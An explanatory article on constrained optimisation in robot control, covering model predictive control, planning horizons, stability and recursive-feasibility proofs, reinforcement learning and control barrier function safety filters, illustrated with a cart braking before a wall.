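# Constrained optimisation in robot decision-making: how constraints, objectives and planning horizons interact

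## How a robot's decision becomes an optimisation problem

A robot that walks, drives or reaches for things must decide many times a second what its motors do next. One common method is to frame the choice as an optimisation problem and have a computer solve it. The designer supplies an objective (a number that scores each possible motion), a set of constraints (conditions the motion must meet) and a horizon (how far ahead in time the motion extends). The computer then searches for the best-scoring motion among those that meet the constraints. This approach is called optimal control, and drones, robot arms, cars and legged machines all use versions of it.

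The objective, constraints and planning horizon are specified separately, but they affect each other in a working robot. A well-placed constraint can make an otherwise dangerous reward for speed harmless, though whether the constraint works can depend on how far ahead the robot plans.

The mathematics dates mostly from the 1950s. In the United States, Richard Bellman found a way to compute the best decisions by working backwards from the end, and in the Soviet Union, Lev Pontryagin found conditions that the best path must satisfy at every instant. Rudolf Kalman solved the special case of linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where the solution is a simple feedback rule. None of these methods easily handled a complicated machine under many constraints. The workaround was to optimise over a short window and keep moving the window forward. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*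 (Bertsekas, 2024) traces this approach to the folklore of the 1960s and 1970s and to chemical process control, where it became known as model predictive control (MPC). Refineries change slowly enough for a slow computer to keep up, but robots needed faster ones. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (Wensing, Posa and colleagues, 2022) dates the use of optimisation for the torques of robot arms to the 1990s and for simulated humanoids to the 2000s, with a burst of work on balance before the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots. *Model predictive control of legged and humanoid robots* (2023) reports that 19 of 28 papers at a 2022 legged-robot workshop had the keywords "model predictive" or "receding horizon".

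### The general problem

In continuous time the problem reads

$$\min_{x(\cdot),\,u(\cdot)}\ \int_0^T \ell\big(x(t),u(t)\big)\,dt \;+\; L\big(x(T)\big)$$

subject to

$$\dot x(t)=f\big(x(t),u(t)\big),\qquad x(0)=x_0,\qquad u(t)\in U,\qquad x(t)\in X \qquad \text{for } 0\le t\le T.$$

The state $x(t)$ is the set of numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, such as positions and speeds. The control input $u(t)$ is what the robot can set directly, such as a motor torque. $T$ is the horizon. The running cost $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each instant of the plan, such as the energy spent or the distance from a target, and the integral adds up these penalties. The terminal cost $L$ adds a penalty for the state in which the plan ends.

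The second line lists the conditions. The dynamics model $f$ gives $\dot x$, the rate at which the state changes, for each state and input. The plan has to start from $x_0$, the robot's current state. $U$ is the set of inputs the motors can deliver, and $X$ is the set of states the designer allows. Mathematicians call the problem infinite-dimensional because its unknowns are curves, with a value at every instant.

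Wensing and colleagues use almost the same formulation for walking robots. They add the forces between the feet and the ground as unknowns, and their constraints include joint limits, torque limits, friction and tasks such as keeping an object in a camera's view.

As written, $U$ and $X$ are hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet even if breaking them would lower the cost. A plan that meets them all is feasible. If no such plan exists, the problem is infeasible, and a solver can only report this. A soft constraint lets the plan break a limit but adds a penalty to the cost when it does. Designers usually implement this with a slack variable $s\ge 0$, replacing $g(x)\le 0$ with $g(x)\le s$ and adding $\rho s$ to the cost, where $\rho$ is a weight the designer chooses. If all the state limits are soft, the problem will nearly always have a solution, but that solution may violate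 the limits.

Bertsekas mentions penalties as the simpler alternative to working out in advance which states the robot can occupy without getting trapped. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lets the cost of a step be infinite, and an infinite penalty is equivalent to a hard constraint. A penalty with a finite weight may or may not be large enough to have the same effect.

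### A cart and a wall

Later sections return to the example of a cart driving along a straight track towards a wall. Its top speed is 2 m/s, its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s each second, and it earns reward for speed.

- State: $x=(d,v)$, the distance $d$ to the wall in metres and the speed $v$ towards it in metres per second.
- Control input: the acceleration $a$, in m/s², negative when the cart brakes.
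- Dynamics: $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$.
- Objective: maximise $\int_0^T v\,dt$, which is the same as minimising a running cost $\ell=-v$ with no terminal cost.
- Constraints: $-1\le a\le 1$, $0\le v\le 2$ and $d\ge 0$ at every instant.

Only the braking limit matters here; the equal limit on speeding up is included for completeness. A designer who would prefer the cart to stay at least half a metre from the wall, but doesn't require it, could add the soft constraint $d\ge 0.5-s$ and a penalty of $\rho s$.

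This problem is small and assumes an exact dynamics model, which no real robot has, but it still has three features that cause trouble. The objective rewards only speed, while the owner presumably wants goods moved without damage to the wall, so speed is a proxy objective, a stand-in for the real aim. Braking takes time, so the acceleration at one moment affects whether the cart can still respect $d\ge 0$ later. The problem also leaves out everything after $T$, so a horizon shorter than the braking time could leave the cart unsafe.

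### From curves to a list of numbers

A computer cannot search over all possible curves. The standard remedy is to cut the horizon into $N$ steps of $h$ seconds, hold the input constant within each step, and keep track of the state only at the joints. For the cart that gives

$$d_{k+1}=d_k-h\,v_k-\tfrac12 h^2a_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+h\,a_k,$$

and the integral in the objective becomes a sum of the distances $h\,v_k+\tfrac12h^2a_k$ that the cart covers in each step. With a horizon of 3 seconds and steps of a tenth of a second, $N$ is 30. The unknowns are 30 accelerations and the 60 distances and speeds that follow from them, with 60 equations from the dynamics to tie them together. The limits now bind only at the joints. For the cart that loses nothing, since it never backs away from the wall and so comes closest at the end of each step, but a robot that moves in a less simple way can break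 a limit between two joints if the step is too coarse.

These step equations are exact because the cart is simple. For most robots, the computer has to approximate the motion within each step. Wensing and colleagues describe two families of methods for doing this. Shooting methods simulate the robot forward from the chosen inputs. Collocation methods fit polynomials to the motion and require the polynomials' slopes to agree with the dynamics model at selected points. Both are "direct" methods, which turn the curves into numbers before optimising. Wensing and colleagues find that direct methods are almost universal in robotics.

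The difficulty of the resulting problem depends on its formulas. The cart's formulas are all linear, with no squared unknowns or products of unknowns, so the problem is a linear program. If the designer adds $w\,a_k^2$ to the cost of each step, with $w$ positive, to discourage harsh driving, the cost becomes quadratic while the constraints stay linear, and the problem becomes a quadratic program (QP). Both problems are convex, which means roughly that a halfway mix of two feasible plans is also feasible and that the cost has a single valley. A plan that no small change can improve is therefore the best plan overall.

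The problem becomes non-convex when the cart can steer across an open floor with a pillar in its way. The cart can pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs through the pillar. A solver that works by small improvements will probably end up on the same side as its first guess, even if the other route is much shorter. Nonlinear dynamics can cause the same difficulty without any obstacles.

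Contact with the ground makes the problem especially hard for legged robots. A foot can push on the ground only while touching it. If $\varphi$ is the gap under the foot and $\lambda$ the upward force on it, the rule is $\varphi\ge 0$, $\lambda\ge 0$ and $\varphi\lambda=0$, so at least one of the two must be zero at all times. Over a whole plan, the robot must choose which feet touch down and when. Wensing and colleagues note that a method that searches over these choices must, in the worst case, go through every possible sequence. Designers therefore often fix the order of footfalls beforehand, though they may choose a poor one.

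Another way out is a cruder model. The linear inverted pendulum treats a walking robot as a mass that stays at a constant height $z$ above its feet. If $c$ is the horizontal position of the mass and $p$ the point on the floor where the net ground force acts, then

$$\ddot c=\omega^2(c-p),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{g/z},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. The equation is linear, and so is the condition that $p$ stay within the outline of the supporting feet, so planning a walk reduces to a QP. What the model leaves out is everything about joints and torques. It also shows why legged robots are in such a hurry. For a mass 1 m up, $\omega$ is about 3.1 per second, so an uncorrected lean grows nearly threefold every third of a second.

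(The vocabulary is a little treacherous. "Linear MPC" in this literature means linear dynamics and constraints with a quadratic cost, so what the computer solves is a quadratic program.)

### Planning again and again

A single plan soon goes stale, because the model is slightly wrong, or somebody shoves the robot, or the floor is slippery. MPC deals with this by replanning all the time:

1. Estimate the present state from the sensors.
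2. Solve the finite-horizon problem with that state as $x_0$.
3. Apply the first input of the plan for one step.
4. Discard the rest, or keep it only as a first guess for the next solve.
5. Return to the start, with the window one step further on.

Engineers also call this receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves further ahead as the robot advances. The robot almost never carries out a whole plan. Its actual path consists of the first moves of many plans, each with a different end point, and no step in the loop optimises that path as a whole. The path can therefore be poor even if every plan is optimal when judged on its own.

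The second step also has a deadline. *Tailoring Solution Accuracy for Fast Whole-body Model Predictive Control of Legged Robots* (2024) describes a controller for the MIT Humanoid. The controller runs one solver iteration at each control instant, starting from the previous solution, and then interpolates along the plan to compensate for the computation time. In such cases, the plan that reaches the motors is not fully optimised, and the next iteration continues to improve it.

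### The value function, and learning by trial

Bellman's method delivers more than a plan. It gives every state $x$ a number $V(x)$, the lowest total cost obtainable from that state onward. This is the value function. With time in steps, and with $f(x,u)$ now standing for the next state and $\ell$ for the cost of one step, it satisfies

$$V(x)=\min_{u\in U}\ \big\{\,\ell(x,u)+\gamma\,V\big(f(x,u)\big)\big\}.$$

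The lowest total cost from the current state is the cost of the next step plus the lowest total cost from the state it leads to, with the step chosen to minimise this sum. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later costs less weight. MPC usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, so later costs count in full.

For a finite horizon, the equation can be solved backwards from the last step, where the value of each state is its terminal cost. At each earlier step, the algorithm tries every input from every state, adds the cost of the step to the value of the resulting state, and records the smallest sum. For a cart that starts within 10 m of the wall, a grid of 0.1 m by 0.1 m/s has 2,121 states, and with 21 possible accelerations each backward pass compares about 44,500 state-input pairs. States beyond the wall get an infinite cost. A laptop does this almost instantly, but the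 table of values grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes the method impractical for most legged robots.

If $V$ were known, the planning horizon would hardly matter, because $V$ accounts for everything after the plan ends. Even a one-step plan with $V$ as its terminal cost would be as good as a plan that never ends. Bertsekas treats MPC as a practical compromise that optimises the next few steps and uses an approximation of $V$ as the terminal cost.

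He finds the same design in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which searches many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a trained neural network. AlphaZero needs the search because the network alone would pick moves instantly but too inaccurately.

Reinforcement learning (RL) seeks the same optimum from experience. Its object is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. Its setting is the Markov decision process, in which an action leads to the next state with some probability and at some cost. The simplest learning rule that Reiter and colleagues present goes as follows. The robot is in state $s$, acts, pays $\ell$ and lands in $s^+$. The program then adjusts its estimate of the value of $s$:

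$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[\,\ell+\gamma V(s^+)-V(s)\,\big].$$

The bracket measures how inconsistent the current estimates are with the step just taken, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the discrepancy to correct. The rule uses no dynamics model. Under some technical conditions, the estimates converge over many steps to the true value of the policy in use. To find the best policy, the program must also improve its actions as it learns, for instance by switching to those with the lowest estimated cost.

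For the cart, this means thousands of runs, preferably in simulation. The cart tries roughly random accelerations and often hits the wall. Over time, the estimated costs become high for states that tend to precede a crash. The basic procedure cannot include a hard constraint, so the designer sets a large cost for hitting the wall. This is a soft constraint, and the cost may not be large enough to prevent crashes.

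The main practical difference between MPC and RL is when the computation happens. MPC solves an optimisation problem on the robot at every step. RL does most of its computation beforehand, and the finished policy, usually a neural network, maps state to action without solving an optimisation problem. Reiter and colleagues regard the two methods' strengths as nearly complementary. MPC suits cases where data are scarce and a decent model exists, and it can guarantee that constraints are met to the extent that the model is accurate. RL suits cases where experience is plentiful, but it struggles with safety. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats both as approximations to a single dynamic programming problem.

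The categories also overlap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* that a policy that learns in a simulator depends on the simulator's equations of motion, and in that sense is also model-based.

### The layers of a legged robot

Wensing and colleagues judged that the most general form of the problem, which leaves the choice of contacts free and models every joint, is intractable on a moving robot. The usual response is to split it into layers. Slow layers plan far ahead with a rough model, while fast layers use a detailed model to compute what the robot should do now.

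At the top, a planner picks a route and footholds. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) puts such modules at fewer than 30 updates a second, and *Perceptive Locomotion through Whole-Body MPC and Optimal Region Selection* (2023) cites a system that recomputes its footholds about five times a second.

Below the planner, MPC works out how the body should move and how hard the feet should push. Gu and colleagues list humanoid controllers that run at rates from 5 Hz to 300 Hz, the fastest of which treats the robot as a single rigid body. The 2023 survey of MPC for legged robots gives a range from 10 Hz to 1 kHz. The quadruped controller in *Frequency-Aware Model Predictive Control* (2018) planned 1.0 second ahead, updating its plan about 70 times a second with the baseline method and about 40 times a second with the paper's own method.

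The whole-body controller comes next. It has no planning horizon and computes joint accelerations, contact forces and torques only for the present instant. This restriction makes it fast because, with the robot's posture and velocity fixed at their current values, the full equations of motion are linear in those three unknowns. The problem is therefore a QP, which the controller solves again every 1 to 10 milliseconds.

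The QP normally keeps physics, friction and torque limits as hard constraints and treats the other aims, such as following the MPC's plan, as weighted terms in its objective. Some designs rank the aims in strict priority instead. In the 2018 quadruped, the first priority was to satisfy the equations of motion and keep the planted feet still, the second was to follow the planned motion of the body and swinging legs, and the third was to match the planned contact forces. Torque and friction limits applied at every level. Gu and colleagues note that a weighted problem is quicker to solve but lets a minor task interfere with an important one.

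| Layer | What it decides | How far it looks | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Route, footholds | Several footsteps or more | Below 30 Hz |
| MPC | Body motion, contact forces | Around a second | 5 to 300 Hz for humanoids |
| Whole-body QP | Joint accelerations, forces and torques | The present instant | 100 to 1,000 Hz |
| Motor control | Currents in the motors | The present instant | 200 to 1,000 Hz |

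Real robots do not always fit into just one of these rows. The MIT Humanoid's controller runs MPC on the full body model at 90 to 200 Hz and interpolates the result at 1 kHz for the joints, and its description includes no separate whole-body QP. Some systems now also place a learned component above an optimising one. In *CADENCE* (2026), a learned planner decides a quadruped's steps every 40 milliseconds without a gait schedule, and a model-based controller carries them out. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) trains its learning layer with thousands of MPC problems running in parallel, and the resulting stepping patterns do not repeat in a fixed rhythm.

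This split creates problems at both levels. A controller that accounts for only the present instant has difficulty respecting position limits, because whether a moving limb can stop short of an obstacle depends on its motion over the next moments. Wensing and colleagues call such limits precarious under instantaneous control and take this as a reason to plan ahead. At the planning level, a plan that is feasible for a crude model may be infeasible for the actual machine, because the model omits joint and motor limits. *Perceptive Locomotion* attributes errors further down the stack, which end with feet slipping, to reduced models in the contact planner.

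## What proofs show about looking a limited distance ahead

A proof can show that a robot will never hit a wall, for every starting state and every later moment that its assumptions cover, which no number of test runs can do. The proofs for the cart from the previous section need only school arithmetic, and the proofs of the general theorems about MPC follow much the same steps.

### The cart's stopping distance

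At its top speed of 2 m/s, the cart needs 2 seconds to stop, since its brakes take off 1 m/s each second. At any speed $v$ it covers $v^2/2$ metres while stopping, which comes to 2 metres at top speed. (These figures let the cart release its brakes at the instant it comes to rest. Holding each input for a full tenth of a second would change the distances by about a millimetre.)

Suppose the cart plans 0.5 seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second. It can cover at most 1 metre in 0.5 seconds, so the wall has no effect on its plans until it is 1 metre away. Until then, the best plan is to continue at full speed. That plan is still feasible at exactly 1 metre, because it ends just as the cart touches the wall. The cart carries out the first tenth of a second and is then 0.8 metres away. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it would now travel 0.875 metres in the next half second, so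 no feasible plan exists, and it would hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s. More than half a second earlier, the cart had passed the last point where it could stop, but it kept finding feasible plans until it was 0.8 metres away.

A longer horizon fixes this, but a horizon equal to the stopping time is slightly too short. Suppose a cart is 2.195 metres from the wall, moving at its full speed of 2 m/s, with a horizon of 2 seconds. One of the best-scoring plans holds full speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes for 1.9 seconds. The plan is feasible, although the cart is still moving at 0.1 m/s when it reaches the wall at the end. After the first step, the cart is 1.995 metres from the wall and still moving at full speed, which is 5 millimetres too close to stop in time.

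Extending the horizon by one replanning step, to 2.1 seconds, removes the gap. After the cart carries out the first step of a feasible plan, the remaining 2.0 seconds of that plan still avoid the wall. Full braking brings the cart to rest in that time and covers less ground than any other choice, so it avoids the wall too. Braking and then standing still is therefore a feasible plan for the next round, and the same argument applies to every round after that.

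Another option is to keep the short horizon and add a terminal condition, which is a constraint or cost on the last state of the plan. The simplest version requires the cart to be at rest when its 0.5-second plan ends. This is safe, since a cart at rest can stay there. But no plan can meet the condition from a speed above 0.5 m/s, so the cart can never go faster than that. With replanning every tenth of a second, it settles at 0.4 m/s, because the first step of each plan uses up a fifth of the braking time. A 10-metre run that takes 5 seconds at full speed takes about 25 seconds under this condition.

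A better terminal condition requires only that the cart could still stop from the final state:

$$v_T^2\le 2\,b\,d_T ,$$

where $b$ is the maximum braking, here 1 m/s², and $d_T$ and $v_T$ are the distance and speed at the end of the plan. The wall now affects a 0.5-second plan from 3 metres away, 1 metre for the plan and 2 metres for the braking that might have to follow it. The cart drives at full speed until it is about 2 metres from the wall and then brakes at the limit. No controller could get it there sooner without a collision. The condition works for any horizon, even a single step, because the inequality already accounts for everything after the plan ends.

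### Recursive feasibility

A good terminal condition gives the cart recursive feasibility. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) defines this property using a set $A$ of states. From every state in $A$, the planning problem has a solution, and the first input of the optimal plan leads to another state in $A$. If the model is exact, a robot that starts in $A$ therefore never meets an infeasible problem.

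The usual way to prove the property is to require every plan to end in a terminal set $X_f$ of safe states, each with an allowed input that keeps the robot in $X_f$. If the robot has a feasible plan now, it can build one for the next step by dropping the input it has just used, keeping the rest, and adding one that keeps it in $X_f$. For the cart, $X_f$ is the set where $v^2\le 2d$, and the added input is full braking, or no input once the cart is at rest.

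The constraints of the original problem rarely have this property by themselves. A cart 10 centimetres from the wall at 2 m/s meets the conditions $d\ge 0$ and $0\le v\le 2$, but it cannot brake in time to avoid hitting the wall. Grüne writes that constructing a constraint set with this property is very difficult in general.

A sufficiently long horizon can replace a terminal set. Let $X_N$ be the set of states from which an $N$-step plan exists. Without a terminal condition, these sets shrink as $N$ grows, because a longer plan has more constraints to meet. If they stop shrinking at some length, requiring a plan of that length already excludes every doomed state. For the cart, the sets stop shrinking at 2 seconds, and the extra tenth of a second in the calculation above ensures that the state after the first move is still in the final set. Grüne notes that whether the sets stop shrinking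 is also hard to verify on real systems.

He also gives a third route, which relies partly on the objective. If the objective penalises distance from a resting point, and a safe neighbourhood of that point exists, then a long enough plan will enter the neighbourhood because doing so keeps the penalty low. The designer doesn't need to know where the neighbourhood ends. The argument fails for the cart's original objective, which rewards speed regardless of whether the cart ends up anywhere safe.

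### Proof that the robot reaches its target

A cart that never moves is also recursively feasible, so the designer of a robot with a target state wants a further property, stability: the robot stays near the target if it starts near it, and converges to the target if it starts further away. The standard proof requires a cost $\ell(x,u)$ that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The target here is $x=0$ to keep the formulas short.

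Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, sets out the proof with a terminal set $X_f$ and a terminal cost $V_f$. The main assumption is that every state $x$ in $X_f$ has an allowed input $u$ for which the next state $f(x,u)$ is also in $X_f$ and

$$V_f\big(f(x,u)\big)\le V_f(x)-\ell(x,u).$$

The terminal cost $V_f$ must fall by at least the cost of the step, so $V_f$ overestimates the actual cost of the rest of the journey. $V_N(x)$ is the cost of the best $N$-step plan from $x$, including its terminal cost.

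1. From state $x$, the solver finds the best plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$, which ends at a state $x_N$ in $X_f$.
2. The robot applies $u_0$ at a cost of $\ell(x,u_0)$ and arrives at $x^+$.
3. From $x^+$ there is a ready-made candidate plan: $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$, followed by the input $u_f$ that the assumption provides at $x_N$. It is feasible because it ends in $X_f$.
4. The candidate costs $V_N(x)-\ell(x,u_0)$, plus the correction $-V_f(x_N)+\ell(x_N,u_f)+V_f(f(x_N,u_f))$. By the assumption, this correction is zero or negative.
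5. The best plan from $x^+$ costs no more than the candidate, so $V_N(x^+)\le V_N(x)-\ell(x,u_0)$.

The cost of the best plan, $V_N$, therefore falls at every step until the robot reaches the target. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The proof also needs $V_N$ to be small near the target. Rawlings calls this the most involved part of the proof and warns that the MPC literature has been confused about what it requires.

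In one of his examples, the state is a single number $x$ that the controller can change by at most 1 per step, so $x^+=x+u$ with $-1\le u\le1$. The step cost is $(x^2+u^2)/2$. A terminal cost of $0.809\,x^2$ and the terminal set $|x|\le1.618$ satisfy the main assumption exactly, with $u=-0.618\,x$. From $x=3$, the best two-step plan moves $x$ toward 0 by 1 twice, for a total cost of 8.309. After the first move, the best two-step plan from $x=2$ has a cost of 3.309. The total falls by 5, exactly the cost of the first step. The horizon also determines where the robot can start, because two steps reach the terminal set from any $x$ up to 3.618 and each further step adds 1 to that limit.

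The proof uses optimality only in its fifth step, which requires the new plan to be no worse than the shifted old one. A solver that starts from the shifted plan and improves it slightly would also meet this requirement, which matters for robots whose computers don't have time to finish the optimisation.

Grüne credits Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, with what was probably the first systematic account of these conditions. He also points out that with terminal conditions and a short horizon, the total cost can be much higher than the best achievable over an unlimited future. The cart that must come to rest every half second is an extreme case. The difference disappears as the horizon grows.

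### Stability without terminal conditions

A suitable terminal cost is easy to find for the one-number system but hard for a walking robot. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2005) proved in *Model predictive control* that MPC can be stable without a terminal cost if the horizon is long enough. Their proof assumes that the best achievable cost is bounded in terms of the distance from the target, so a robot near the target can reach it at low cost. It also assumes that the running cost can't stay near zero while the robot stays far from the target. For the most favourable cases, they give an explicit formula for a sufficient horizon.

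Grüne gives a sharper formula for costs that grow with distance from the target. Suppose that from any state the best plan of any length up to $N$ costs at most $G$ times the cheapest possible single step from that state. Then the cost of the best plan falls by at least $\beta\,\ell$ at each step, where

$$\beta = 1-\frac{(G-1)^N}{G^{N-1}-(G-1)^{N-1}},$$

and the controller is stable whenever $\beta>0$. For $G=2$ this takes 3 steps, for $G=5$ it takes 9, and for $G=10$ it takes 23. The number $G$ measures how long the cost lingers. A robot that can remove most of its error at once has a small $G$ and can manage with a short horizon, whereas one that must first move away from its target, as when a car parks in several manoeuvres, has a large one.

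The same $\beta$ limits the extra cost of planning over a short horizon. The robot's actual total cost is at most $1/\beta$ times the lowest possible, or 1.5 times when $G=2$ and the horizon is three steps.

Since $G$ depends on $\ell$, changing the objective can shorten the required horizon, and Grüne notes that a good choice can shorten it considerably. But some systems have a minimum horizon that depends only on how the input can move them, so changing the objective can't reduce it. Rawlings describes a system with two coordinates and one input, in which an input $u$ moves the first coordinate by $u$ and the second by $u^3$. If the plan must end exactly at the target, one step is enough only for starting points on a single curve, two steps are enough for part of the plane, and three are enough everywhere.

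### How the objective sets the horizon

Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, asked how the choice of objective affects the horizon that a controller needs. They studied running costs of the form

$$\ell(x,u)=\|h(x)\|^2+\varepsilon\,\|u\|^2 .$$

The designer chooses the outputs $h(x)$ and the weight $\varepsilon$ that penalises effort. The outputs are the quantities that the controller should drive to zero, such as the angle of an arm. There are no terminal conditions and no limits on the input.

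Their first theorem bounds the horizon from the total cost. Let $\sigma(x)$ measure how far the state is from the target. Suppose that the best total cost over an unlimited future is at most $c_V\,\sigma(x)$. Suppose also that there is a function $W$, between $b_W\sigma$ and $c_W\sigma$, whose rate of change is at most $-k\,\sigma+\ell$. The second condition means that when the running cost is zero, the state must be approaching the target, so a designer can't choose outputs that miss a lasting error. If the robot replans every $\Delta t$ seconds, any horizon $T$ with

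$$T>\frac{c_V\,(c_V+c_W)}{k\,b_W\,(1-M)},\qquad M=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k\,b_W\,\Delta t}{c_V+c_W}\Big)$$

makes the controller stable. The important constant is $c_V$. If the total cost can be small, the best controller must remove the error quickly, and a short plan then captures nearly all that matters. The bound is sufficient and probably far from tight. It grows without limit as $\Delta t$ shrinks, which probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of real controllers.

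If the penalty on effort is small enough, the controller forces the outputs to zero at once. Whether this reduces $c_V$ depends on what the rest of the robot does while the outputs are at zero.

Reversing a car with a trailer shows the difficulty. Suppose the only output is the car's distance from a straight line. A driver who keeps the car exactly on the line holds this output at zero, the best possible score, but any small angle between car and trailer grows until the trailer folds against the car. To straighten the trailer, the driver has to steer the car off the line for a while. Control engineers call outputs non-minimum-phase if the rest of the state fails to settle when the controller holds them at zero. Outputs are minimum-phase if the rest of the state does settle, or if there is no other state left to settle.

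For minimum-phase outputs, Westenbroek and colleagues prove that any horizon, however short, gives a stable controller once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For non-minimum-phase outputs whose leftover motion grows exponentially, they prove that any finite horizon fails to give a stable controller once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. When effort is barely penalised, the controller can bring its cost over a finite horizon close to zero by forcing the outputs to zero and letting the rest of the state diverge, because most of the damage occurs after the plan ends.

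A large penalty on effort can also cause failure. If the system moves away from its target in every direction when left alone, a controller with such a penalty does too little to hold it there unless the horizon is long. A system with both problems has a minimum horizon below which no value of $\varepsilon$ works.

Their two-state example is

$$\dot\xi=-2\xi+\eta+u,\qquad \dot\eta=-10\,\xi+\eta,$$

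with $\xi$ as the only output. Left alone, with $u=0$, this system is stable: it oscillates and dies away, and the swings shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every two seconds. But if a controller holds $\xi$ at zero, the second equation becomes $\dot\eta=\eta$, and $\eta$ grows 2.7-fold every second. A simple feedback rule $u=-k\,\xi$ shows how too much effort does the harm. The system remains stable for $k$ from 0 up to 8 and becomes unstable above 8.

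The stabilising plan is to hold $\xi$ at about a fifth of $\eta$, which makes $\eta$ shrink at the rate at which it would otherwise grow. With no penalty on effort, its total cost over an unlimited future is $0.02\,\eta^2$. The harmful plan, $\xi=0$, has no output cost, only the cost of the effort needed to hold $\xi$ at zero as $\eta$ grows. A controller therefore chooses the harmful plan unless its horizon is long enough for the accumulated effort to make that plan more costly. For small $\varepsilon$ and frequent replanning, a rough calculation gives a shortest stable horizon of about $\tfrac12\ln(0.04/\varepsilon)$ seconds, which is about 3.0 seconds for $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and 5.3 seconds for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The required horizon grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, consistent with the theorem, but in this system each hundredfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds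 only 2.3 seconds.

The result also applies to the backward computation of value functions from the previous section. If that computation starts from a value of zero everywhere, $k$ passes with time steps of $\Delta t$ yield the same controller as MPC with a horizon of $k\,\Delta t$. The minimum horizon for MPC therefore also determines the minimum number of passes.

These theorems don't apply to reinforcement learning, so Westenbroek and colleagues tested it in simulation. They used soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, on a frictionless model of an arm driven by a motor through a springy joint. With the angle of the arm as the output, fixing the output over time determines all the other motion, so the output is minimum-phase. The algorithm quickly learned to stabilise the arm when the penalty on effort was small and struggled when it was large. With the angle of the motor as the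 output, it struggled at every penalty they tried, even after 300,000 samples.

The pattern matches the theory, but the investigation is preliminary and covers only one algorithm and one simulated machine. The test also goes slightly beyond the theorem, because the proof of failure assumes growth, whereas a frictionless arm with a still motor swings on its spring for ever without its swings growing. The practical advice is still to penalise the part of the machine that has to end up in the right place, and to be careful about a sensor or joint that can read zero while something else moves.

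The theorems assume that the solver finds exact solutions in continuous time. Westenbroek and colleagues warn that penalising control effort very lightly leads to abrupt control inputs, which can make the motors chatter and force the solver to use finer steps. These finer steps may offset some of the reduction in computation from a shorter horizon.

### Barrier conditions

The braking inequality $v^2\le 2bd$ can replace the horizon entirely. Define

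$$h(x)=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. The safe set is the set of states where $h\ge0$. In general, a safe set is a set of states from which some control keeps the constraints satisfied for ever. A barrier condition is a limit on the present input that keeps the state inside the set. In its simplest form it reads

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge -r\,h(x),$$

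where $r$ is a positive rate constant. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-rt}$, so a margin that starts positive can never reach zero.

For the cart, with $b=1$, the dynamics give $\dot h=-v-v\,a$. The barrier condition for a moving cart is then

$$a\le \frac{r\,h}{v}-1 .$$

When the cart is at 3 metres and moving at 2 m/s, $h$ is $3-2=1$. With $r=1$, the acceleration can be at most $1/2-1=-0.5$, so the cart must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. At 4 metres it may hold its speed, and at 2 metres, where $h=0$, it must brake fully. Raising the rate constant $r$ to 10 would let it hold its speed until 2.2 metres. Larger values of $r$ make braking later and harsher, with less room for error.

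Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this form of the condition because earlier versions were too strict. One earlier rule didn't allow $h$ to fall at all, which would force the cart to brake fully whenever it moved, however far away the wall was. By contrast, a rule that acts only at the edge of the safe set allows anything until the system gets there, and the control input then jumps. Ames and colleagues also prove that their condition is general enough that, under mild assumptions, every bounded set that the system never leaves has a function $h$ that satisfies it.

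The condition is linear in the input for any robot whose dynamics have the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, as those of most arms and vehicles do. A computer can therefore enforce it with a small quadratic program. If another controller proposes an acceleration $a_{\text{des}}$, the cart solves

$$\min_a\ (a-a_{\text{des}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\le\frac{r\,h}{v}-1,\quad -1\le a\le1 .$$

This is a safety filter, a component that changes a proposed action only as much as needed to meet a safety condition. At 3 metres and 2 m/s, it replaces a proposed action of 0 with $-0.5$ and leaves one of $-0.8$ unchanged. The proposed action can come from any source, such as a person or a learned policy.

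Ames and colleagues put the performance goal inside the program as well. For a car with adaptive cruise control, $V=(v-v_{\text{goal}})^2$ measures how far the speed is from the driver's choice. In outline, their program is

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \text{effort}(u)+p\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V\le -c\,V+\delta,\quad \dot h\ge -r\,h .$$

The slack $\delta$ makes progress towards the chosen speed a soft constraint, while distance remains a hard one, so the car gives up speed when the two conflict.

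In their first simulation, a car starts at 18 m/s, with a chosen speed of 22 m/s, 150 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s. The safety rule is a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, $h=D-1.8\,v$, where $D$ is the distance to the car in front. The simulated car kept its gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, because nothing in the program limited the force at the wheels. Adding a force limit with the same $h$ would leave some states with no allowed input. Ames and colleagues therefore derived a new $h$ that includes the braking distance, so that every state in the safe set has an input that meets both limits. Their lane-keeping example uses the same formula as the cart, with the edge of the lane as the wall and sideways speed in place of $v$.

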